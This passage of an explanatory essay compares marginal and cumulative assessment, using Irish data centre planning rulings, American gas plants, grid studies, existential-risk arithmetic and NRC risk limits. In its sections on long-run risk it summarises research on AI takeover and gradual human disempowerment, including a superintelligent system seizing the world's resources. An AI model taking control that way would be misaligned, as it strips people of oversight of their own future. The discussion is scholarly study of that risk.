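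The Supreme Court first interpreted section 15 in February 2026, when it overturned the refusal by Ireland's planning commission, An Coimisiún Pleanála, to let Coolglass build 13 wind turbines in County Laois. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that the Chief Justice described section 15 as a binding legal obligation that courts can enforce. But the court did not accept that the law creates a rigid presumption in favour of projects that help the climate. Addleshaw Goddard's *Coolglass clarified* (2026) explains that public bodies must apply the climate objectives flexibly, within their existing powers.

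A month later, the High Court applied this ruling to a project that would increase emissions. The Ennis campus would have six buildings, 66 diesel generators and a 120 MW gas-fired power plant, according to Climate Case Chart's *Colin Doyle et al. v. An Bord Pleanála*. Colin Doyle, a retired scientist, challenged the permission with two environmental groups and two other residents. They argued that the commission should have followed four steps:

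1. Work out how much of the electricity sector's ceiling was left.
2. Calculate the emissions of the data centre.
3. Compare the two.
4. Refuse permission if the data centre did not fit.

If the campus used 1.75 TWh a year, all from gas at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would emit 0.7 million tonnes a year, or 3.5 million tonnes over five years, which is more than a sixth of the ceiling. Irish power stations emitted about 7 million tonnes in 2024, and at that rate they would use up the whole ceiling in less than three years. The commission would find no room for any new source unless it assumed a steep fall in existing emissions.

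Mr Justice Richard Humphreys rejected the challenge on every ground. *Data Centres, Climate Obligations, And Mathematical Argument Limitations* (Martin, 2026) sets out the judge's main reasons. Section 15 does not expressly mention carbon budgets or sector ceilings, although the commission had considered them. Because the section is flexible, the commission does not have to calculate a project's emissions in every case. Its decision was lawful if it fell within the range of outcomes that could be consistent with the climate objectives as far as practicable, and the opponents had not shown that it fell outside that range. They had also left out the developer's promise to buy renewable electricity.

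Planners may start by presuming that a project meets the climate duty if it complies with the local development plan. This leaves part of the cumulative assessment to the people who wrote the plan. It works if they added up the emissions from everything the plan allows, but much less well if they only marked a site as suitable for a data centre.

The promise to buy renewable electricity was important to the result. A company can sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for the output of a particular wind or solar farm. If the contract persuades an investor to build a wind farm that would not otherwise exist, it offsets some of the extra demand. If it covers an existing wind farm, it mostly changes whose electricity counts as green, because other customers now get less of it. The data centre also needs power when there is no wind. If it uses 1.75 TWh a year and contracts for the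 same amount from new wind farms, but only 60% of their output arrives when it needs power, it still takes 0.7 TWh from other sources. The surplus wind power is used by others or wasted. An assessor who reports net emissions of zero has assumed that the surplus always replaces fossil fuel.

The developer also pointed to the EU's Emissions Trading System, which limits the total emissions of power stations and factories across Europe and makes them buy permits. An extra tonne in Ireland should mean one tonne less elsewhere. The judge allowed the commission to take this into account, but did not accept that taking part in the system is enough by itself to satisfy Irish climate law. The result again depends on the denominator, because the European total may stay the same while Ireland's electricity sector goes over its own ceiling.

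Humphreys had some reservations about the outcome. Martin quotes his remark that it was not immediately obvious why projects with net emissions should be allowed "to use the sky as an open sewer for free". Humphreys nonetheless refused permission to appeal in May 2026. Irish Examiner's *High Court dismisses appeal to challenge €1.6bn Ennis data centre* reports that he found no meaningful public interest in an appeal and thought further delay would be unfair to the developer, which had already lost two years. He called it inherently implausible to attack, on climate grounds, a developer that had gone out of its way to buy renewable power. The Supreme Court also rejected the opponents' application to appeal in October, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026).

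### A refusal in Mayo and a concession in Buckinghamshire

Under the Ennis judgment, the commission may take the sector's total into account but does not have to. It did so on 15 September 2026, when it overturned the county council's approval of a data centre near Killala in County Mayo on appeal and refused permission (Coimisiún Pleanála's *Case reference* (2026) gives the formal record). Doyle had lodged that appeal as well.

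The Mayo project would have used 50 MW on average, a quarter of the figure for Ennis. According to The Journal's *Data centre plans for Co Mayo overturned due to impact on electricity*, the commission found that the project relied largely on the electricity sector keeping within its emissions ceilings and on the country reaching net-zero emissions by 2050. The company had no long-term contract for renewable power, and it had not shown that it could use the nearby wind farms or that the grid had enough capacity.

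Less than two weeks later, The Irish Times reported that the commission had approved a large extension to Google's data centre in Dublin. Google had secured its grid connection in 2021. One condition of the permission was that Google show evidence of "engagement with power purchase agreements" before starting construction, which is a weaker requirement than a signed contract.

The Mayo project was the smallest of the three, and the only one the commission refused. Officials looked at what each developer had arranged to offset or supply its own demand. If they had ranked the projects by share of national electricity, they would have refused Ennis before Mayo. Their approach gives developers a reason to pay for new wind farms, but it doesn't limit the number of data centres. If fifty companies each had a good contract, the same reasoning would support approving all fifty, even though the country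 might not have enough sites for the wind farms they had promised.

In the United Kingdom, a data centre approval failed because of a mistake at the screening stage, which determines whether a project needs a full environmental assessment. The local council twice refused permission for a very large data centre on protected land at Iver, in Buckinghamshire, outside London. The minister responsible for planning then took over the decision and approved the project without a full assessment. Environmental groups went to court, and in January 2026 the government admitted a "serious logical error" and stopped defending the approval.

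The error was that officials had decided the project would have no significant effects by relying on the developer's mitigation measures, which were not legally binding. The law firm Gowling WLG, in an article on Mondaq, calls this a failure of process, not a change in the government's support for data centres. The government did not concede that it should have added up the effects of several data centres, and the case sets no precedent on that question.

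Its facts are still relevant to cumulative assessment. The developer had left out the full assessment partly because larger data centres nearby had not needed one. Each exemption can then become the reason for the next, much as each AI model can become the baseline for its successor. A cumulative assessor would instead have treated the nearby data centres as a reason to examine the new one more closely.

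### Adding up the American gas plants

Many American developers plan to build their own gas-fired power plants beside their data centres instead of waiting for a connection to the public grid. *The Power Behind AI*, a report by Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues for the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaigning non-profit, counted 74 such plants. Together they would have a capacity of 143 GW and could emit 662 million short tons (about 600 million tonnes) of greenhouse gases a year.

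The United States emits roughly 6,200 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so the average plant on the list would add about 0.13% and all 74 together would add almost 10%. That is close to the total for the imaginary country's hundred data centres. An official who sees only one application has no reason to calculate the combined figure.

But 662 million tons is a maximum. To get a Clean Air Act permit to build a plant, a company must state the plant's "potential to emit", the pollution it would cause if it ran at its maximum allowable capacity with the required controls. For plants without permit documents, Bird and colleagues estimated the figure themselves. Those estimates cover seven of the ten largest plants, including the largest, a plant in Ohio at 53 million tons, and make up 72% of the ten plants' total.

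If all 74 plants ran without stopping, they would generate about 1,250 TWh a year, more than a quarter of the electricity the United States uses now. BloombergNEF, a research company, forecasts that all American data centres together will need 106 GW in 2035, less than the plants' combined capacity of 143 GW. Some of the plants will therefore probably go unbuilt or stand idle much of the time. If companies built half of the capacity and ran it at 60%, emissions would be about 200 million tons a year, or 3% of the national total. That is still several times what Guidi and colleagues estimate for the 403 large sites operating in 2024 and 2025.

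| Figure | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|
| 37 to 54 million tonnes of carbon dioxide | Estimate of actual emissions from 403 large sites, May 2024 to April 2025 |
| 662 million short tons of greenhouse gases a year | Maximum for 74 planned gas plants, partly from permits and partly estimated |
| 106 GW of demand in 2035 | Forecast for all American data centres |
| Up to 12% of American electricity in 2028 | Top of a forecast range, compared with 4.4% in 2023 |

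The forecasts can also change quickly. BloombergNEF raised its figure by 36% in seven months, so an assessor who took the earlier forecast as the background would have used a figure more than a quarter below the newer one.

Bird and colleagues also leave out some emissions. Most of the permit figures exclude the data centres' own diesel generators, and the total excludes leaks from new pipelines and emissions from the power plants that will supply data centres through the public grid. But a marginal assessor would subtract the emissions that would occur without these gas plants. If a data centre would otherwise have bought coal-fired electricity from the grid, its gas plant might even reduce emissions. If it would otherwise have waited for solar panels and batteries, nearly all of the gas plant's emissions are additional.

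Local air pollution needs a separate calculation for each region, because people's exposure depends on the plants upwind of them. The same 74 plants could release 44,281 tons of nitrogen oxides and 32,684 tons of fine particles a year. Ten would be in Ohio, six in western Pennsylvania and four in West Virginia, so people in the Ohio River Valley could live downwind of several. Federal air-quality rules limit how much pollution new sources can add in some areas.

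### Whether one project can carry the national total

Judges and developers often object that it is unreasonable to make a single applicant assess effects across a whole country. Opponents of a new Tesco store in Cavan, Ireland, argued that its assessment should have covered transport emissions nationwide. The judge, Humphreys, called such a duty "impossibly onerous" and "unworkable", according to the legal database CaseMine. He relied on an earlier Supreme Court ruling about a cheese factory, whose opponents had wanted the developer to assess emissions from the farms that would supply its milk.

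Practical difficulties support this view. A supermarket company does not know the plans of every other developer in the country, and a hundred applicants would each have to calculate the same total, probably with different results. A local planning official is poorly placed to decide whether the country should use its remaining emissions budget for a data centre, a hospital or a cement works. Applications arrive in no particular order, so a strict ceiling would favour whoever applied first. O'Loan's *The ninth circle of climate hell* reports that Humphreys, in a later case about a gas-fired power plant, warned that turning national budgets into limits on individual projects "would potentially stifle all development".

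In the power plant case, he accepted that the right comparison was with what would happen if the commission refused permission. A modern gas plant may replace an older, dirtier one, and the commission had limited this plant to backing up renewable energy until the end of 2050. But he pointed out that demand for energy keeps rising. A new plant replaces an old one only if the old one then runs less, and a growing number of data centres may keep both running.

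Some of the practical objections are easy to answer if a government agency publishes the national total each year, because a developer can then compare its own emissions with that figure. Humphreys suggested something similar in October 2025. His approach, which William Fry, the law firm that acted for Tesco, calls a roadmap, is to estimate a project's net emissions, compare them with the room available under the budgets, and then consider what is practicable. This was non-binding guidance, and after the Coolglass ruling he did not require the commission to make the comparison for Ennis.

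The objection about authority is harder to answer, and it is a good argument for making the cumulative decision in a national plan. A government can decide how much electricity data centres may use, weigh this against the needs of homes and factories, and answer to voters for the choice. Individual approvals would then be marginal decisions within that total. But this works only if the plan limits approvals. Ireland has the national ceilings, yet it has let data centres' share of electricity use rise from 5% to almost a quarter in ten years. Nobody applies the ceilings if planners treat them as a matter for the government and the government does not turn them into a limit for data centres.

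Legislators can close part of this gap by changing a few words. Northern Ireland's climate act expressly requires government departments to act, as far as possible, consistently with the duty to keep within the carbon budgets. O'Loan expects a future opponent to use this wording against a major project. The Irish court's first reason for rejecting the Ennis challenge was that section 15 doesn't mention budgets, and that reason would not be available in Northern Ireland. In the Republic, some lawyers think the ceilings have more force than the Ennis judgment suggests. After the Coolglass ruling, the planning lawyer Fred Logue told The Journal that authorities would have to refuse anything "manifestly inconsistent with carbon budgets or sectoral ceilings". No court has yet found that a data centre meets that test.

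### Grid studies, one connection at a time or in batches

Engineers routinely assess additions to electricity networks together. Before a large customer connects, the network operator studies whether the lines and substations can carry the extra load. Suppose an area has 300 MW to spare and three companies each want to build a 150 MW data centre there. Any one of the data centres would fit within the spare capacity, but all three would need 450 MW.

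If the operator compares each application with today's network, all three pass, because each needs 150 MW and the network has 300 MW to spare. Together they would need 450 MW and overload the lines. To avoid this, operators have traditionally studied applications in order and counted each accepted project as part of the network before studying the next. The first two data centres then pass and use up the spare capacity. The third needs a new line costing, say, €90 million, and its developer has to pay for all of it, like the tenth company on the threshold curve.

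In a batch study, the operator adds up all three loads first and finds that the area needs the new line. It can then charge each company €30 million. This is fairer to the third company, which differs from the others only in having applied later. If the operator instead studies projects one at a time and the first company withdraws after the third has paid for its study, the operator has to repeat the work, because the remaining two would fit without a new line. A batch gives everyone the same deadline to commit or leave, so the operator needs to repeat the calculation less often. The drawback is that a developer who is ready to build must wait for the next batch.

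In 2023, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told grid operators to study new power plants in groups and to require larger deposits, because years of studying them one at a time had produced long queues full of projects that were never likely to go ahead. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has proposed studying large electricity users, such as data centres, in batches.

Speculative applications complicate any cumulative assessment. If each of the three companies has applied in three areas but will build in only one, the operator sees 450 MW of requests in each area, although on average only 150 MW will appear. Ordinary customers may pay for unused lines if the operator plans for every request, but the network may be too weak if it ignores them. Larger deposits help because they make companies less likely to apply where they don't intend to build. Bird and colleagues' list of gas plants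 has the same weakness because it includes plants as soon as companies announce them.

Network operators can add up projects more easily than planning authorities because all applications in an area come to them, megawatts are a common unit, and overloaded equipment fails. Operators also decide what counts as background load. Google could tell the Dublin planners that it had held a grid connection since 2021, so its extension was in effect already part of the existing load. The company behind the Mayo project, by contrast, had to show that there was spare capacity. It had chosen the county because of electricity constraints around Dublin, as The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned on climate* (2026) reports.

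A grid study does not cover emissions, however, and a region with grid capacity for ten more data centres might have no room in its carbon budget for any. Ireland's energy regulator could have linked the two by requiring customers to offset their emissions as a condition of connecting to the grid. It declined, arguing that the climate act gave it no power to set connection policy on that basis, according to TechCentral.ie's *Even when it's not about data centres it's about data centres*. Lynn Boylan, an Irish member of the European Parliament, called the regulator's policy "legally untenable" after the Coolglass ruling. The planning commission had argued in the Ennis case that carbon budgets and sector ceilings were tools of national government and not limits on individual projects.

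## Long-run risk: single steps, single centuries and slow accumulation

Ireland's ceiling for electricity emissions covers five years. Philosophers who study existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, add up risks over thousands of centuries. The increment they assess is often a change in one century's risk, and the background is the risk in all the other centuries.

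If the chance of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving T centuries is (1 − r)^T. At 1% a century, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred centuries. At 20% a century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is 11%. The table shows how some changes would affect the 37% figure.

| Change | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|
| None (1% in every century) | 36.6% |
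| One century's risk falls to zero | 37.0% |
| One century's risk doubles to 2% | 36.2% |
| Every century's risk rises to 1.1% | 33.1% |
| Every century's risk falls to 0.5% | 60.6% |

Doubling the risk for one century lowers the long-run chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points, while a permanent rise of a tenth of a point lowers it by 3.5. An assessor who looked only at the coming century would judge the doubling worse, because it adds a full point to that century's risk. A developer that releases a dangerous model on its own servers and later withdraws it has made a temporary change. If it publishes the weights, the change may last as long as people keep copies.

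### What one safer century is worth

Many people who want to reduce existential risk think it is very high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a higher risk often makes action to reduce it less valuable, even though it would seem to make action more important.

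Thorstad starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and extinction ends everything. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals four centuries at a risk of 20%, and almost a thousand at 0.1%. Suppose people now reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries unchanged:

- The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
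- If humanity survives, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r.
- The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v.

Halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk in every century is higher, halving it for this century removes more danger but protects a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only one century's worth of value.

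A risk reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is less valuable when background risk is high. A tenth of a point is worth 0.001 × v/r, which is half a year at a background risk of 20% and fifty years at 0.2%. Likewise, an AI model that added a tenth of a point to this century's risk would do a hundredth as much damage at 20% as at 0.2%. In the Kings County case, the Californian court rejected a method that made a power plant look better the more polluted the surrounding air was. Thorstad's arithmetic has the same property, but it is correct because humanity can die out only once, so extinction this century destroys less expected future if humanity would probably have died out soon anyway.

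However, it values one change at a time. Suppose five separate dangers each contribute 4 percentage points to a total risk of 20% per century. Permanently removing one adds 1.25 centuries to an expected future of 4 centuries. Removing a second adds 2.1 centuries, a third 4.2 and a fourth 12.5, and removing the fifth eliminates the risk. An assessor who judged each safety programme with the other four dangers still present would credit it with only 1.25 centuries, and might reject all five programmes.

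Thorstad also tests more generous assumptions. One is that the future becomes more valuable as the population grows and people live better. If the Nth century, counting this one as the first, is worth N² times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 4.5 present centuries when the background risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%. Another is that people can cut the risk by 10% in this and every later century. If all centuries are equally valuable, the gain at 20% risk is only five-ninths of a century.

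### Cumulative figures and ignored dangers

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies this reasoning to published estimates. A version appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

One mistake is to quote cumulative risk when people can only influence the risk of the next century or so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is right (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8), but it treats the reduction as a gain in the chance of surviving all ten million centuries. For that chance to reach even one in a hundred million, the risk per century must be below about two in a million.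 If the present risk is 15% to 20% per century, people would have to cut it by a factor of roughly 100,000, and every later generation would have to keep it that low.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods put the number of such catastrophes at between 5 and 14 per 100,000 centuries, and the cost of saving a year of life at $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculated these costs with other dangers included:

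| What the spending achieves | Total risk 1% a century | Total risk 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% less biological risk in every century | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 1% less biological risk in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. The top left figure matches the original estimate by coincidence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 10,000 future centuries, and Thorstad's formula multiplies by 1/r², which is also 10,000 when r is 1%.

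Thorstad reads the original estimate as assuming that the spending reduces risk in every century. But the calculation gives the same answer if the spending reduces risk in only one century and no other danger ever threatens humanity. On that reading, the estimate is flawed because it assumes, without saying so, that the future will be safe.

Thorstad's third objection is that if birth rates settle where some demographers expect, only 20 to 30 billion more people may ever be born, far fewer than 10^16. This objection is less secure than the other two because it depends on projecting birth rates over centuries.

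### If the danger is temporary

The main reply is that existential risk may be high now but fall sharply once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It restores much of the value of acting now, because people who survive the dangerous period can expect a very long future. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, starting from 20%. The unit is the value of one century.

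| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If risk does not fall, the same action is worth 0.1. Advocates of a very high value therefore have to assume that the dangerous period will be short and that risk will then fall to an extremely low level and stay there. If the target is one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to the target.

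Thorstad doubts the reasons people give for expecting such a fall. One is Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would be responsible for less than seven times as many people as either country's government. Thorstad allows that unity might make existential risk up to twenty times as important to a large country, but the hypothesis needs a far larger change.

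Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a rational society would spend more and more on safety. Thorstad considers this economic argument the best available, but objects that the largest risks come more from new technology than from consumption. He adds that safety research can be dangerous too, since a method for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. A commenter on the online version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that the result depends mainly on safety research reducing risk exponentially, and fast enough.

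Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that settlement would help much against engineered diseases or hostile AI. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of space but shares some of the worry, suspecting that humanity cannot last without a "real game-changer".

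Advocates don't have to be certain that the risk will fall, because even a 10% chance of the best case in the table is worth 16 centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online reply, cites an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 people. With numbers that large, even a very small chance of lasting safety dominates the calculation. Thorstad would have to show that such a future is extremely unlikely, which is much harder than showing that nobody has proved it likely. But the advocates' conclusion then depends on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate reliably.

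### Damage that carries over

In Thorstad's basic model, a century without a catastrophe leaves the next century no worse off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers what happens if damage short of a catastrophe carries over. On the usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI system taking control of the world's resources. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken economic, political and military systems until a shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.

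Suppose a major shock strikes every ten years, and the first has a 1% chance of causing such a collapse. If the chance stays at 1%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving ten shocks. If each decade's disruptions raise the chance of collapse by only one percentage point, so that the tenth shock has a 10% chance, humanity's chance of surviving all ten falls to 57%.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040 in which no AI application threatens humanity's survival on its own. People no longer trust the news because of fabricated videos, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments use AI to watch their citizens, and criminals have taken over household devices. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other cannot organise a response.

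Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is much more closely connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic supports the claim that a crisis can spread everywhere, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control of its future without a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any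 of whom can refuse to cooperate.

AI could weaken these ties through steps that each make sense to the people taking them:

1. A company replaces workers with AI because it is cheaper, and its competitors follow or lose business.
2. Households earn and spend a smaller share of national income, so companies pay less attention to what they want.
3. The government collects more of its tax from AI profits, which leaves it less reason to educate its citizens or respond to them.
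4. It automates its offices and police, so fewer officials are in a position to refuse a bad order.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to press for laws and public attitudes that favour more automation.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they can still buy food, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops needing its citizens in one way. But Norway still needs them as workers, officials and soldiers, so it does not show what happens when most of these needs weaken together.

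In the milder version, people remain prosperous but lose influence over the economy and the state. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Nobody has to plan this, and every AI system involved may do exactly what its user asked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local, often rational decisions to delegate.

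Thorstad's calculations don't cover this outcome, because they treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. Thorstad also leaves aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. If people had no say over that authority, Kulveit and colleagues would count that transfer of power as the catastrophe.

### Why testing each model can miss it

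Suppose loan officers at three banks each wrongly refuse 8% of creditworthy applicants, and their mistakes are independent. All three banks wrongly refuse about 0.05% of those applicants. An AI system wrongly refuses only 5%, so each bank has a good reason to switch. When the first bank does, the share wrongly refused by all three falls to 0.03%. When the second installs the same system, the share rises to 0.4%, because the two banks now make identical mistakes. When the third follows, it reaches 5%, about 100 times the share before any bank switched.

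Each bank correctly compared the system with the officers it was replacing, and correctly found that the system would make fewer mistakes. The harm came from the loss of independent second opinions, which none of the banks measured. An assessor who measured that loss would have found an improvement at the first bank and most of the damage at the third. The developer could not have found the harm by testing the model before release, because it depended on how many banks would buy the system.

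A fixed baseline would not solve this problem, because comparing each model with the tools of 2023 shows how much more the model can do but not how many decisions people have handed over to it. A new version that is no more capable but costs half as much could speed up that transfer and still pass every capability test.

Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do for risks that could spread between banks. Authorities could also limit the total, but they would first need to know what to measure.

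### Objections

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario and the account by Kulveit and colleagues leave out how societies resist. In both, each change reinforces the next and meets almost no resistance. People have organised against disruptive technology before, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who won limits on AI in 2023. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds, so Jedlička considers a uniform worldwide loss of control unlikely.

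This is a good reason to doubt that present trends will simply continue, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed, since Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that an automated police force could stop protests before they grow. Jedlička's alternative is not reassuring either, because it includes serious conflict between people who depend on AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it, possibly before the technology has reached the level they fear.

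The theories are also hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues expect the milder form of disempowerment to look like prosperity, with rapid growth and better public services. Critics who expect AI to go well predict the same, so good economic news would not settle the disagreement. Evidence about the ties themselves would be more useful. The theory would look much weaker if wages fell sharply as a share of national income in several countries and their governments remained just as responsive to voters.

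Even if the theory is correct, it may be impossible to show that a particular step contributed to the harm. Parfit's principle that people can act wrongly as members of a group does not solve this problem. In the example of the two gunmen, everyone knows that bullets killed the victim, but a bank that replaces its loan officers today belongs to a group whose combined harm is still a prediction.

### Attempts to measure the accumulation

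Researchers began trying to measure parts of this process in 2026. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI models for signs of what it calls situational disempowerment, for example when a person's work with an AI model expresses values that are not their own. The paper distinguishes this from deferring to the model. If people who work this way outcompete those who don't, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people value. But someone may take bad relationship advice from a chatbot and still vote, strike or change banks, so single conversations are weak evidence of how much influence people have over institutions.

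*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how quickly institutions might lose the ability to act without AI. It assumes that this capacity erodes by 8% a year, a figure based on earlier research into how organisations lose knowledge when they outsource work. At that rate, half the capacity disappears in about eight years. The paper also tries rates from 3% to 15%, for which the halving time ranges from about 23 years to just over four. These times depend on the assumed rate, which nobody has measured for institutions that use AI.

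*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale for human agency, from 0 for no meaningful influence to 1 for strong influence. It treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back, so dependence on AI alone does not qualify. The scale does not specify whose influence counts or how to combine it into one number. A country where a thousand people control every AI system might receive the same score as one where everybody has a small say.

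Kulveit and colleagues suggest simpler measures, including AI's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends tracking military systems over time, because small losses of control may go unnoticed until commanders have given up their authority. Both proposals need a baseline, so governments and companies would have to record now which decisions people still make. Reconstructing that record later would be difficult.

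## Limits on the total: risk budgets, compute quotas and caps

If a government had recorded which decisions people still make, it would need a rule for what to do as AI took over more of them. A marginal test cannot provide one, because it treats the hundredth addition the same as the first. Regulators in other fields have used caps, which bar further additions once the total reaches a set level, and sliding limits, which allow only smaller additions as the total rises.

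Suppose risk starts at 100 units and each release adds 10. A marginal limit of 15 units per release would allow every release. A cap of 150 on total risk would allow five releases and block the sixth. A sliding limit might allow 15 units per release while the total stays within 150, and 1 unit per release after that. It would also allow the first five, but the sixth developer could still release after cutting the added risk to 1 unit. Unlike the marginal limit, the cap and the sliding limit both require an estimate of total risk.

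### How American regulators limit changes to nuclear plants

Nuclear power plant operators often ask for permission to change how they run their plants, for example by testing certain valves less often. One such change may add very little risk, but an operator can make dozens over a plant's lifetime. In the late 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote guidance on how much risk each change is allowed to add. The draft (NRC, 1997) required increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" to be small.

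The main measure is core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. Engineers calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways in which equipment and people can fail and how often each combination of failures is likely. Under the NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, published in 2018, an application goes through four stages:

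1. The operator defines the change and identifies every system and procedure it affects.
2. It analyses the effects. The plant must keep several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, whatever the risk model shows.
3. It plans how to monitor the equipment afterwards, so that it notices if the change does more harm than predicted.
4. It submits the application with its calculations and a record of earlier changes that the risk model does not yet include.

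The NRC then compares the added core-damage frequency with these limits:

| Added core-damage frequency per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the application |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

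A second set of limits, each ten times lower, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can be protected. A change has to satisfy both sets.

If a reactor has a core-damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 and its operator makes five changes that each add 0.9 in 100,000, the total rises to 9.5 in 100,000. A sixth would push it past 1 in 10,000, so each later change must normally add less than 1 in 1,000,000. But the guide does not set an absolute cap. A hundred further changes of 0.9 in 1,000,000 would each fall into the top row of the table and together almost double the risk.

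The NRC has some protection against this. If there are signs that a plant's total is considerably above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects the operator to look for ways to reduce it. The signs include a partial calculation that already exceeds the limit and a worrying operating history, so the NRC can act before anyone has worked out the full total.

The record of past changes also makes it harder to split a large change into small ones. Ideally the risk model includes earlier changes, so each new application starts from the plant's current state. For approved or pending changes missing from the model, the operator must report each one's calculated effect, any promises it made to compensate and the results of monitoring. An operator can combine several related changes in one application, but it must show that their total effect is acceptable. The NRC wants this record partly to check that operators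 use risk analysis to make plants safer, not only to justify relaxing requirements.

In July 2026 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed a proposed rule that comes closer to a cap. According to the committee's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), certain plant changes would have to add less than 5 in 10,000,000 to core-damage frequency, and the cumulative figure would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. Once a plant reached that total, even a tiny increase would not meet the requirements. The committee broadly supported the rule but noted that it depends on the quality of the risk model and on how later updates to the model affect the comparison.

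Both the guide and the proposal apply to one reactor at a time. The United States has about 95 reactors, and if each had a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the country could expect about one such accident a century. With 950 reactors, it could expect one a decade, although each reactor would still meet the same limit. The NRC therefore assesses the cumulative effect of changes to a reactor, but not the cumulative risk from adding reactors.

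### Pollution allowances in clean areas

American air-pollution law limits the total pollution from many sources. The Clean Air Act's programme for preventing significant deterioration, which Congress added in 1977, applies to areas where the air is cleaner than national standards require. Without it, companies could pollute these areas until they barely met the standards. The programme sets a baseline concentration for each area and a maximum rise above it. The law calls this maximum an "increment", although it limits the sum of all additions rather than a single one.

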